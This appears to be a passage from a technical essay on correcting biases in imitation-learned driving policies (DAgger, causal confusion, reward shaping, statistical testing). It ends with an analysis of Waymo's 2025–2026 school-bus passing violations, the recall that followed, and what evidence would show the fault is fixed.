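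The opposite disagreement, where a policy has a large open-loop error but drives well in closed loop, is often harmless. For example, the policy may change lanes two seconds later than the human did. But the disagreement could also mean that the simulated traffic is too forgiving, such as when other cars always brake in time after the policy cuts in.

### From the simulator to the road

Even good closed-loop results may not predict how a policy will drive on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem and distinguishes two kinds of error. A simulator that is easier than reality gives *false confidence* because it misses real failures. One that differs from reality in other ways can produce *false alarms*, which are failures that would never happen on the road. Importance weights correct neither error,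 since they change how much each simulated result counts but not whether it is realistic.

Only 61 of the 235 studies reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. This matters because an improvement in one area may not carry over to another. More realistic images, for instance, don't make simulated pedestrians behave more realistically.

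One way to locate the gap between simulation and reality is to replace simulated parts with real ones step by step. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested a small vehicle in full simulation, in two setups that mixed real and virtual parts, and on a real indoor course. If a failure appears only once the real camera is in use, for example, the simulated images are the likely cause. But a small vehicle indoors is still very different from a full-size car in traffic.

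Averages can also hide the gap. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that planners' scores differed by only about 1 per cent between real sensor data and the simulator's version of the same scenes. That is encouraging for typical scenes, but if night scenes made up 2 per cent of the test and the simulator halved their scores, the average would also change by about 1 per cent. Scores should therefore be compared separately for each type of scene.

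Track tests can reveal a simulator's false alarms more easily than its false confidence. If a simulator estimates a failure rate of 6 per cent on unlit roads, 200 trials with a dummy on a dark test track are enough to check it. If there are no failures in those trials, the true rate on the track is probably below 1.5 per cent, so the simulator overestimated the failure rate, at least for conditions like those. Confirming a simulated rate of 0.29 per cent would take more than 1,000 trials without a failure.

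## Correcting a biased policy

If a policy passes cyclists too closely at night, testers have to find out why, because each cause needs a different remedy. Giving night-time recordings more weight may help if the log has few of them, but it won't help if the drivers in those recordings also passed too closely.

| Cause | Remedy | What it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples of an important action | Give those frames more weight, or drop repetitive ones | Some examples in the log | The policy takes the rare action too readily |
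| No examples of recovering from mistakes | Ask the expert what to do in situations the policy reaches | An expert who can answer on demand, and a safe place for mistakes | The policy copies the expert's faults in more situations |
| A misleading cue | Find the inputs that matter, or train more on frames where the cue fails | Control over the inputs, or frames where the cue fails | The policy loses useful information |
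| An expert with bad habits or hidden information | Change the expert and record again | An expert whose driving engineers can change | The policy learns a new habit |
| No dangerous situations in the log | Change the simulated scenes | A realistic simulator | The policy prepares for dangers that never occur |
| Harmful and harmless errors count the same | Add a reward | A reward that penalises the fault | Anything the reward leaves out |

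### Reweighting and selecting frames

In the earlier example, a log contains 950 frames in which a stationary car stays still and 50 in which it sets off. Multiplying the loss on those 50 frames by 19 gives both actions the same total weight, so a policy can no longer do well by never moving.

The weight also distorts the policy's probabilities. If drivers set off with probability p in situations that look the same to the policy, a weight of w on setting off teaches it the probability

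q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 19 and p = 0.1, q is 0.68. A car that sets off whenever q is above one half will go wherever more than 5 per cent of drivers went, which is far too low a threshold for a junction. An engineer can undo the distortion with p = q / (q + w(1 − q)), but the car will then stay put again wherever it can't tell the two cases apart.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, tested such weights in the CARLA simulator. Their policy chooses among eight target speeds, and the weights make common speeds count less. A target speed of zero, the most common, had a weight of 0.29. Removing the weights raised the Driving Score from 82 to 85, with a spread of at most 1 point between training runs. They think this is because a target speed of zero covers both long waits at red lights and brief stops for pedestrians, so a low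 weight on all of these frames lets the policy ignore the brief stops.

They had more success selecting frames by whether the expert's driving changed. They kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 metres per second or the direction of the path by more than half a degree, and a random 14 per cent of the rest. This left 51 per cent of the data. A policy trained with twice as many passes through this smaller dataset scored 5.6 on CARLA's very hard official test, compared with 5.2 for one trained on the full dataset. The difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the discarded frames don't seem to have mattered.

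This kind of selection might also weaken the brake-light shortcut. In the earlier example of a 30-frame stop, the light is off only in the first frame. If the expert's target speed drops to zero in that frame and stays there, the selection keeps that frame and about four of the other 29, which raises the first frame's share from 3 to 20 per cent. Zimmerlin and colleagues did not test for this effect.

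### Active sampling

Rules like these require an engineer to know which frames matter. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) select frames automatically during training. They train several networks to estimate the value of each recorded action, and sample a frame more often when the networks' estimates for it differ. They expect the estimates to differ most on the rare frames in which a misleading cue fails.

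In one test, Gupta and colleagues used a simple traffic game on a grid, where a yellow tile lights up whenever the vehicle ahead has stopped. An agent that obeys the tile instead of the traffic light acts correctly in 98 per cent of the data. With random sampling, training took four times as many steps with the tile as without it. Active sampling removed most of this delay. It also raised the best score by about 40 per cent in a racing game that displayed the previous action on screen. They chose the racing game because it was one of the few, among the 20 they tried, that reliably produced causal confusion.

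Active sampling can't help if the cue never fails in the recordings. It may also keep choosing frames with wrong labels, since these stay hard to predict.

### New labels where the policy errs

DAgger, mentioned at the start, collects the recoveries that careful drivers rarely provide. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set it out as a loop:

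1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every situation the policy reached.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train again.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

DAgger's advantage over cloning grows with the length of the drive. Suppose a drive has T steps and a mistake adds a penalty of at most 1 per step. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the expert's situations, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. For DAgger, the limit is roughly uTε, where ε is the share of disagreements in the situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

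For a one-minute drive with 600 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the limits are 360 for cloning and 0.6u for DAgger. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and DAgger's limit is far lower. But if one wrong action can make a crash unavoidable, u can approach 600, which makes the two limits nearly equal.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart at constant speed, and a policy learned to steer from the game's images. Recording more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

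In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned policy got stuck when it stood right next to one. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert labeled those situations, and later policies learned from the labels how to get free. The same method could teach a car that stays stopped at a green light to set off.

DAgger is much easier to use in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless. On a public road, a safety driver would have to take over before the car reached many of the situations that need labels. DAgger also can't remove the expert's own faults. If the expert passes parked cars too closely, the policy learns to do the same from more starting positions.

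### Finding the inputs that matter

DAgger can also correct a policy that brakes only when the dashboard light is on. When the policy fails to brake for a pedestrian, the light is off and the expert says to brake, so the new data include cases where the policy should brake with the light off. De Haan and colleagues developed a method that needs far fewer expert answers, because it uses them only to determine which inputs the policy should use.

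They begin by training one network that contains many policies. Suppose the possible inputs are a pedestrian ahead, the dashboard light and the car's speed. Each input may or may not cause the expert's action, which gives 2³ = 8 possible *causal graphs*. For each training example, the method picks a graph G at random and sets the inputs outside it to zero. Training minimises

E[ℓ(f(X ⊙ G, G), A)]

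where X is the list of inputs, G has a 1 for each input in use and a 0 for the others, X ⊙ G multiplies the two lists item by item, A is the expert's action and ℓ is the prediction error. After training, an engineer can switch to a policy that ignores the light by changing one digit of G.

The recordings can't show which graph is right, because the light predicts braking so well. The method therefore lets the policies act, which de Haan and colleagues call a *targeted intervention*:

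1. Pick a graph and let its policy act for one episode.
2. Record the return.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the return from the graph, with one weight per input.
4. Pick the next graph, favouring inputs with high weights, and repeat.
5. Keep the inputs with positive weights.

In the car example, policies that use the light would tend to hit pedestrians, so the light should get a negative weight. The linear formula can miss inputs that are useful only together, such as the colour of a traffic light and the lane it applies to.

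Another version uses the expert's answers instead of returns. It runs a mixture of the policies, finds the situations in which they disagree most, and queries the expert about those. Graphs whose policies match the expert's answers score higher.

De Haan and colleagues tested both versions on MountainCar (getting a small car out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games, but not on road driving. They added the previous action to the inputs as a misleading cue. For the Atari games, they first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers meant to represent separate features.

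| Task | Letting the policies act | Asking the expert |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar and Hopper | Nearly as good as without the cue, after tens of episodes | Partial improvement |
| Pong and UpNDown | As good as without the cue, given the same compressed images | Ineffective |
| Enduro | Clear improvement | Ineffective |

DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar results. The cue made no significant difference to GAIL, an imitation method in which the learner acts during training and tries to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. But GAIL took about 1,500 episodes on Hopper.

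The method works best if each input represents one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 when the policies acted and from −140 to −165 when the expert was used. A camera image mixes everything together, so a driving system would first have to separate the dashboard light from the pedestrian. If the policies act, some of them will ignore pedestrians, so they would have to drive in a simulator, with a return that penalises collisions enough to show which ones do.

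Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried a related approach in CARLA. They compressed a bird's-eye view of traffic into 128 variables and tested which helped to predict the car's speed in the recordings. Two did, and a small network used them to set the speed. The table gives the share of 100 drives in each town that ended with the car stuck or in a collision.

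| Policy | Training town: stuck | Collision | New town: stuck | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier imitation method | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| All 128 variables | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |
| Two selected variables | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |

Using all 128 variables gives most of the improvement, and the further effect of selecting two could be due to chance. Another version, which did not separate the variables well, collided in only 4 per cent of drives in the training town but got stuck in 77 per cent. A tester who counted only collisions would have chosen this version, even though the car hardly moved.

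The input also left out traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues considered this harmless because another car was usually in front near the lights. But a policy that stops only because the car ahead has stopped will run a red light when its car is first in line.

### Changing the expert

If engineers know which mistakes to expect, they can add examples of recovering from them to the training data without running DAgger. For drifting out of the lane, they can push the expert's steering off course or shift the camera images, as described earlier.

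An expert can also leave wider margins. PlanT 2.0 grazed obstacles after learning from an expert that passed them very closely. Suppose a policy copies the expert's gap with random errors that have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Widening the expert's gap from 30 to 60 centimetres reduces the share of passes on which the policy touches the obstacle from about 7 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But the wider gap takes the car further into the next lane, so new recordings must also show when to wait for oncoming traffic.

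More varied demonstrations could weaken other shortcuts. If construction sites also appeared in the opposite lane, cones alone would no longer predict a swerve. If the expert started its lane changes at different distances, the policy couldn't rely on one memorised manoeuvre.

Zimmerlin and colleagues started with an expert driver in the CARLA simulator that slowed down for pedestrians still hidden behind parked vehicles. They made it brake later and harder, so that it stopped about 4 metres from a pedestrian who was by then in view. Policies trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert's own collision rate did not change. The researchers attribute the improvement to a clearer training signal, because the camera now showed the reason for braking.

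A person who drove this way would be less careful than one who slowed down early, and a policy that copies this driving may not slow down until someone steps out. An expert that slowed down at every parked van would avoid this problem.

### Changing the scenes

Engineers can also change the traffic around the car. The August 2026 paper *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* trains a second network to make simulated scenes harder for the current policy. The network picks eight road users, changes their speeds and when they appear, and can change the test car's starting state.

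The policy drives both the original scene and the changed one. Each step gets a threat score from 0 to 1, based on time to collision, distance to other road users and to the road edge, collisions, and leaving the road. The score for a whole drive, ξ, is the average over its most threatening steps, adjusted for how abruptly the threat changes. The second network learns to increase

Δξ = ξ(changed scene) − ξ(original scene)

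while the policy learns to drive in the changed scenes. The share of high-threat scenes grows as training goes on.

After about 4 million simulated kilometres, the policy was tested on the harder stage of the NAVSIM v2 benchmark. It scored 96.7 per cent for avoiding at-fault collisions and 94.6 for time to collision, compared with 94.5 and 92.8 for SimScale, the best earlier entry. It scored slightly lower than SimScale for staying on the drivable surface, at 93.7 compared with 94.2. The paper does not report a score for progress, so slower driving could account for some of the gain.

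The paper also compares the full method with ordinary reinforcement learning, random scene changes, and a version that ignores the current policy. This comparison should show whether targeting the policy's weaknesses helps, but the numbers are not usable. All 18 figures for the three alternatives are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for three other systems (NavFormer, RAP and ZTRS), so at least one set must be wrong.

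The training curves provide some separate evidence. With targeted changes, the policy took 2 million miles to reach a collision reward that took 4 million with ordinary training. But the threat score doesn't check whether a good driver could have avoided the danger, so the second network may produce scenes where the danger is unavoidable, as adaptive stress testing tends to. A policy trained on many such scenes could become too cautious in ordinary traffic.

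### Adding a reward to imitation

To an imitation loss, a ten-centimetre error next to a lorry is no worse than the same error on an empty road. A reward for keeping clear of other vehicles makes the error next to the lorry count for more. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study from Waymo, Google and Berkeley, combined such a reward with imitation. Their policy maximises

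expected return + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The second term is higher when the policy gives a high probability to the human driver's recorded action a in situation s, and λ sets how much this counts. The reward for each step is

r = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle and e is how far the car is beyond the road edge, which is negative while it is on the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. The car therefore loses points only within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, or when it is off the road. Everything else, including progress and traffic rules, has to come from the human data.

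The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model ranked the segments by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of these segments, averaged over three training runs. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is relative to the human driver's. All other traffic followed the recordings.

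| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 50% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination failed 38 per cent less often than closed-loop imitation, a relative of GAIL. On all segments it failed slightly more often, though that gap is within the variation between runs. The combination also did worse on all segments than on the harder half. To produce an average of 2.8 per cent, it would have to fail on about 3.9 per cent of the easier half. (This is only approximate, because the test sets come from different periods.)

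Training on hard scenes probably explains part of this, since behaviour cloning shows the same pattern. But when both methods were trained on all segments, the combination failed on 3.4 per cent of the full test set and closed-loop imitation failed on 2.5 per cent, so the reward seems to have made ordinary driving somewhat worse.

Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each policy by type. With the reward, sideswipes fell from 16 to 8 and departures from the road fell from 8 to 2. But collisions after moving into another lane rose from 0 to 7, and hits on the test car by replayed cars rose from 6 to 15. The reward has no term for keeping to the correct lane. Some of the hits by replayed cars are artefacts, because those cars can't brake, but slower driving probably contributed. A small reward for progress restored much of the lost distance without a major rise in failures, while a large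 one made driving less safe.

In a 2026 self-play study, Cornelisse and colleagues instead added human driving to a reward. This also reduced one kind of failure and increased another.

### When a reward corrects a bias

A reward can correct a bias only if the bias lowers the return. In the earlier example, the expert left cyclists 1.5 metres and the policy left them between 1.0 and 1.3 metres at night. If Lu and colleagues' collision term also applied to cyclists, it would penalise only passes closer than 1 metre, so none of these passes would lower the return. The bias would remain even if training included thousands of night-time cyclists.

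Raising the threshold to 1.5 metres would penalise the close passes, but it would also penalise passing a parked car at 1.2 metres, so on a narrow street the car might stop or move into the oncoming lane. Raising the threshold for cyclists alone would target the fault more closely. But if the human drivers in the log also pass cyclists closely at night, the imitation term still rewards the close pass, and the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that reward.

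### Testing a correction

Before correcting a fault, the tester should define it and set aside test cases that nobody will use for training or tuning. The policy in the earlier example passed pedestrians too closely in 12 of 200 encounters on unlit roads. The old and corrected policies should both drive the same new encounters, because the fault may be less frequent than it was in the 200 that revealed it.

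Suppose that in 300 new encounters, the old policy alone fails in 12, the corrected policy alone fails in 1, and both fail in 3. If the two policies were equally good, the 13 encounters in which only one fails would split like fair coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would then be about 0.3 per cent.

Retraining alone might have produced the improvement, since policies trained on the same data with different seeds can have opposite faults. To check, the developer can train several policies with the correction and several without it.

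Testing the policy on related cases shows whether it has learned the right thing. Gupta and colleagues tested their traffic agents in four scenes, including a green light with the misleading tile on and a red light with it off. Ordinary scenes would have hidden the problem, because the tile nearly always matched the light. For the pedestrian fault, the tester could add lit roads at night and pedestrians in different clothing. An unlit road with no pedestrian would reveal a policy that slows down whenever it is dark.

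New faults elsewhere are the hardest to detect. In the same example, unlit roads account for only 200 of every 10,000 encounters, so lowering the failure rate there from 6 to 2 per cent prevents eight failures. A rise from 0.29 to 0.37 per cent in the other 9,800 encounters adds eight. If each policy is tested on separate encounters, the tester needs about 60,000 per policy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a rise. Running both policies in the same simulated scenes should take fewer. The tester can also start with the situations the remedy is most likely to make worse, such as stops at red lights if the remedy gave more weight to setting off.

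The test cases also lose their value if developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 3 per cent, on the same 200 cases. The best version will typically fail about two cases, which looks like a rate of 1 per cent. The developer should choose a version on other data, run the final test once, and collect new cases if the policy needs another correction.

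## Waymo and stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, on the driver's side. Every state requires drivers to stop for it. In autumn 2025, driverless Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo updated its software in November, but some of its cars kept passing them.

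### The violations and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped at the right-hand side of a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. The television station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of the incident. The regulator NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been others.

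On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. The letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), describes a Waymo car driving past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

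The letter also states that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. These five do not necessarily show that the fix failed, because the update reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All 19 violations happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software.

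The 20th violation, on 1 December, is much stronger evidence because the whole fleet had the update by then. The bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute when the car passed, according to a district statement in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The filing covered 3,067 vehicles and formally declared their old software defective. Waymo had already replaced that software, so no car had to go to a workshop.

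### Who found the violations

The Austin labels came from cameras on the buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district has them on all 519 of its buses. The system automatically sends footage of suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, and the registered owner, which for these cars is Waymo, gets a notice in the post.

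Nobody noticed a pattern until the Atlanta incident prompted the district to review its footage. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant chief of the district's police says bus drivers had not reported any of the violations.

School bus camera footage provides good labels by the standards of road data, because it usually shows clearly whether a car passed an extended stop arm, and the company being judged didn't write the account. But the cameras record only what happens near the buses that carry them, so the number of known violations in a city depends partly on how closely its buses are monitored. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Atlanta's schools knew of six cases by 5 December. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents,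 which could mean that there were none or that nobody recorded them.

Waymo also found violations itself. The first one that it attributes to the recalled fault came from its own monitoring and did not lead to a citation. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had gone back in. (This was also on 22 September. The recall report doesn't name the city, so it may or may not be the Atlanta incident.)

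### Waymo's explanation

According to the recall report, the fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off to get out of the way. The recall update makes staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way.

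This account is plausible, and it shows how a sensible behavior can become dangerous when another part of the system changes. But it may not explain every violation. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, while the district had recorded 19 violations in Austin alone. At least seven of those either led to no citation or led to one that Waymo didn't attribute to this fault. FOX 7 also reports that the Austin violations began in the first week of classes in August. Waymo didn't deploy the new release widely until mid-September, so the release is unlikely to have caused the earliest ones.

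The Atlanta incident may have had another cause. Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway and its lights and stop sign were not visible to the car, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, the problem was one of perception, or of how the car should treat a school bus when it can't detect the signals.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

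A violation on 12 January 2026 happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, published a preliminary account of it in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

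The software correctly stopped the car and requested confirmation of whether the bus's signals were on. The failure occurred because a person gave the wrong answer while the car was in service. The recall's change of priorities would not obviously prevent this, because the software would still process the signals as off and have no basis for keeping the car stopped.

The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the worker answered "No". The video may have been poor, the view may not have included the lights, or the sight of other cars driving past may have made "No" seem more likely. Depending on the cause, Waymo could respond with better video, a second opinion, or a rule that the car stays put when its own cameras detect a flashing light. The investigation also covers similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later with a bus on a special-needs route. It was still open when the NTSB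 published its account.

### After the update

School Transportation News reported 24 violations in Austin by mid-January, so five came after the whole fleet had the update. (Education Week reported 23 at the end of the month.) Excluding the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, those five amount to about 0.9 per school week, compared with 1.5 before. If the update had made no difference, a drop at least this large would still happen about one time in five. The Austin numbers therefore couldn't establish whether the update had helped, but the continued violations showed that it hadn't solved the problem.

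On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a *recall query*, which checks whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. The query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the update failed.

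NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the update, so it probably knows of violations that the press has not reported. If its count includes the 19 Austin violations from before the update, at least 20 came afterwards, and news reports account for far fewer. But NHTSA may have counted differently. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a summary of the filing on the small website Bot Mutiny, notes that the filing lists eight Austin citations and marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

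Even if most of the violations came after the update, the rate may have fallen, because the period after the update was much longer. If a fleet had 1.5 violations a week for 12 weeks before an update and half that rate for 30 school weeks after it, it would have 18 violations before the update and about 23 after.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This doesn't contradict NHTSA, because the later incidents could all have happened between November and March, or some could have happened since then without a citation.

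### Why a crash count misses this

When Waymo agreed to the recall, it pointed to its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians. That rate can be accurate and the fault still real, because stopped school buses make up a tiny part of the fleet's driving and Waymo reported no collisions from passing them. Even if ten of the passes had injured someone, Waymo's total to June 2026 would have risen only from about 182 injury crashes to 192, and its reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82 to 81 per cent.

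A reward that counts only collisions has the same gap. Under NVIDIA's starter formula, for example, a car that waits a minute for a stopped school bus and one that drives past it without hitting anyone get the same return if both finish the route. If time runs out before they finish, the car that drove past gets a higher return.

A larger collision penalty helps only if the policy sometimes hits a child during training. Suppose one illegal pass in 10,000 results in such a collision. Then 25 passes would have a 99.75 per cent chance of causing none, and in that case neither the reward nor a crash count would show a problem.

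The obvious remedy is a separate penalty for passing a stopped school bus. Software can detect this in simulation, so the penalty can apply even when no one is hurt. But it would have to outweigh any penalty for blocking a priority vehicle. Otherwise the car would earn a higher reward by passing the bus than by waiting through a long stop, as with the blocked road described earlier. Waymo hasn't published its reward function, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes such a penalty.

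### What would show that the fault is gone

To support a claim that it has fixed the problem, Waymo would need to count its encounters with stopped school buses and reliably label whether each one involved a violation. If about 3,000 independent, labelled encounters included no violations, the 3/n rule would put the violation rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

Data on Waymo's encounters with school buses should not take long to collect. In January, Waymo said that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). It's unclear whether this includes buses that were moving or had their signals off.

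Judging by Waymo's figure, 1 in 1,000 may also be too lenient a standard. If the fleet had 3,000 relevant encounters a week in the autumn of 2025, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of 1 in 2,000 even with the fault present. At that rate, a run of 3,000 clean encounters would happen by chance 22 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate had fallen at all would take about 6,000 clean encounters, and showing that it had fallen tenfold would take 60,000. But if only 300 of the weekly encounters were in Austin, the rate there was 1 in 200, and 3,000 clean encounters there would be convincing evidence of a large improvement.

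An absence of citations is much weaker evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it, reviews it and sends a notice. If a share c of violations ends in a citation, then n encounters without one only show that the violation rate is below about

3 / (c·n)

| Encounters without a citation | Every violation cited | Half cited | One in ten cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
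| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In Austin, c may be fairly high because every bus has cameras, but it could be close to zero in a city without them. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo's statement is still some evidence, since Austin's cameras had been catching about one violation a week, and eight months without a citation there would be a big change. It would be stronger evidence if Waymo published the number of encounters in each city and let someone outside the company check a sample of the recordings.

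School Transportation News also describes a four-hour test with seven buses, which was followed by further violations. Such a test can help engineers understand a fault but can't show that it is gone. Even if each bus had staged an encounter every two minutes, the test would have included only 840 encounters.

Waymo could also rerun the recorded violations in simulation with both the old and the new software, as in the paired test described earlier for corrections. That would show whether the change of priorities works in the scenes that prompted it. It would test the remote worker's answer only if the simulation included people making the same judgement from the same video.

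Waymo's chief safety officer also claims, in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That is a low standard, since human drivers in the Austin district pass school buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year, or about 3,500 times in half a school year. Waymo's cars had done so 24 times by mid-January, which is about 0.7 per cent of the half-year figure. If they made up less than 0.7 per cent of the traffic that met a stopped bus, they passed illegally at a higher rate than other drivers over that period. According to the recall report, Waymo reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the report doesn't give those rates.

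### What caused it

The recall report identifies the features that interacted but doesn't describe how Waymo built them. The tendency to make way for buses could come from a hand-written rule, from training on recordings of drivers pulling aside, or from a reward that penalised blocking other vehicles. The new predictions could have been wrong because school buses with their signals on were rare in the training data. Perception errors may also have contributed, as they seem to have in Atlanta. The query the car sent in January suggests that its software had low confidence about the signals.

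NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for information that could settle much of this, including how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, what part remote workers play, and what caused each incident. It also requested video of each violation alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. If the predictions were at fault, they should show the bus or another vehicle about to move at the moment before the car sets off. If the software never detected the stop arm, the fault lies earlier, in perception.

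Neither the recall report nor the NTSB's preliminary account establishes whether training data, a reward, a rule or perception originally caused the fault. The violations after November could also have a different cause from the earlier ones. More recordings of stopped school buses might help if the predictions were at fault, but they wouldn't help a remote worker who can't see the lights.
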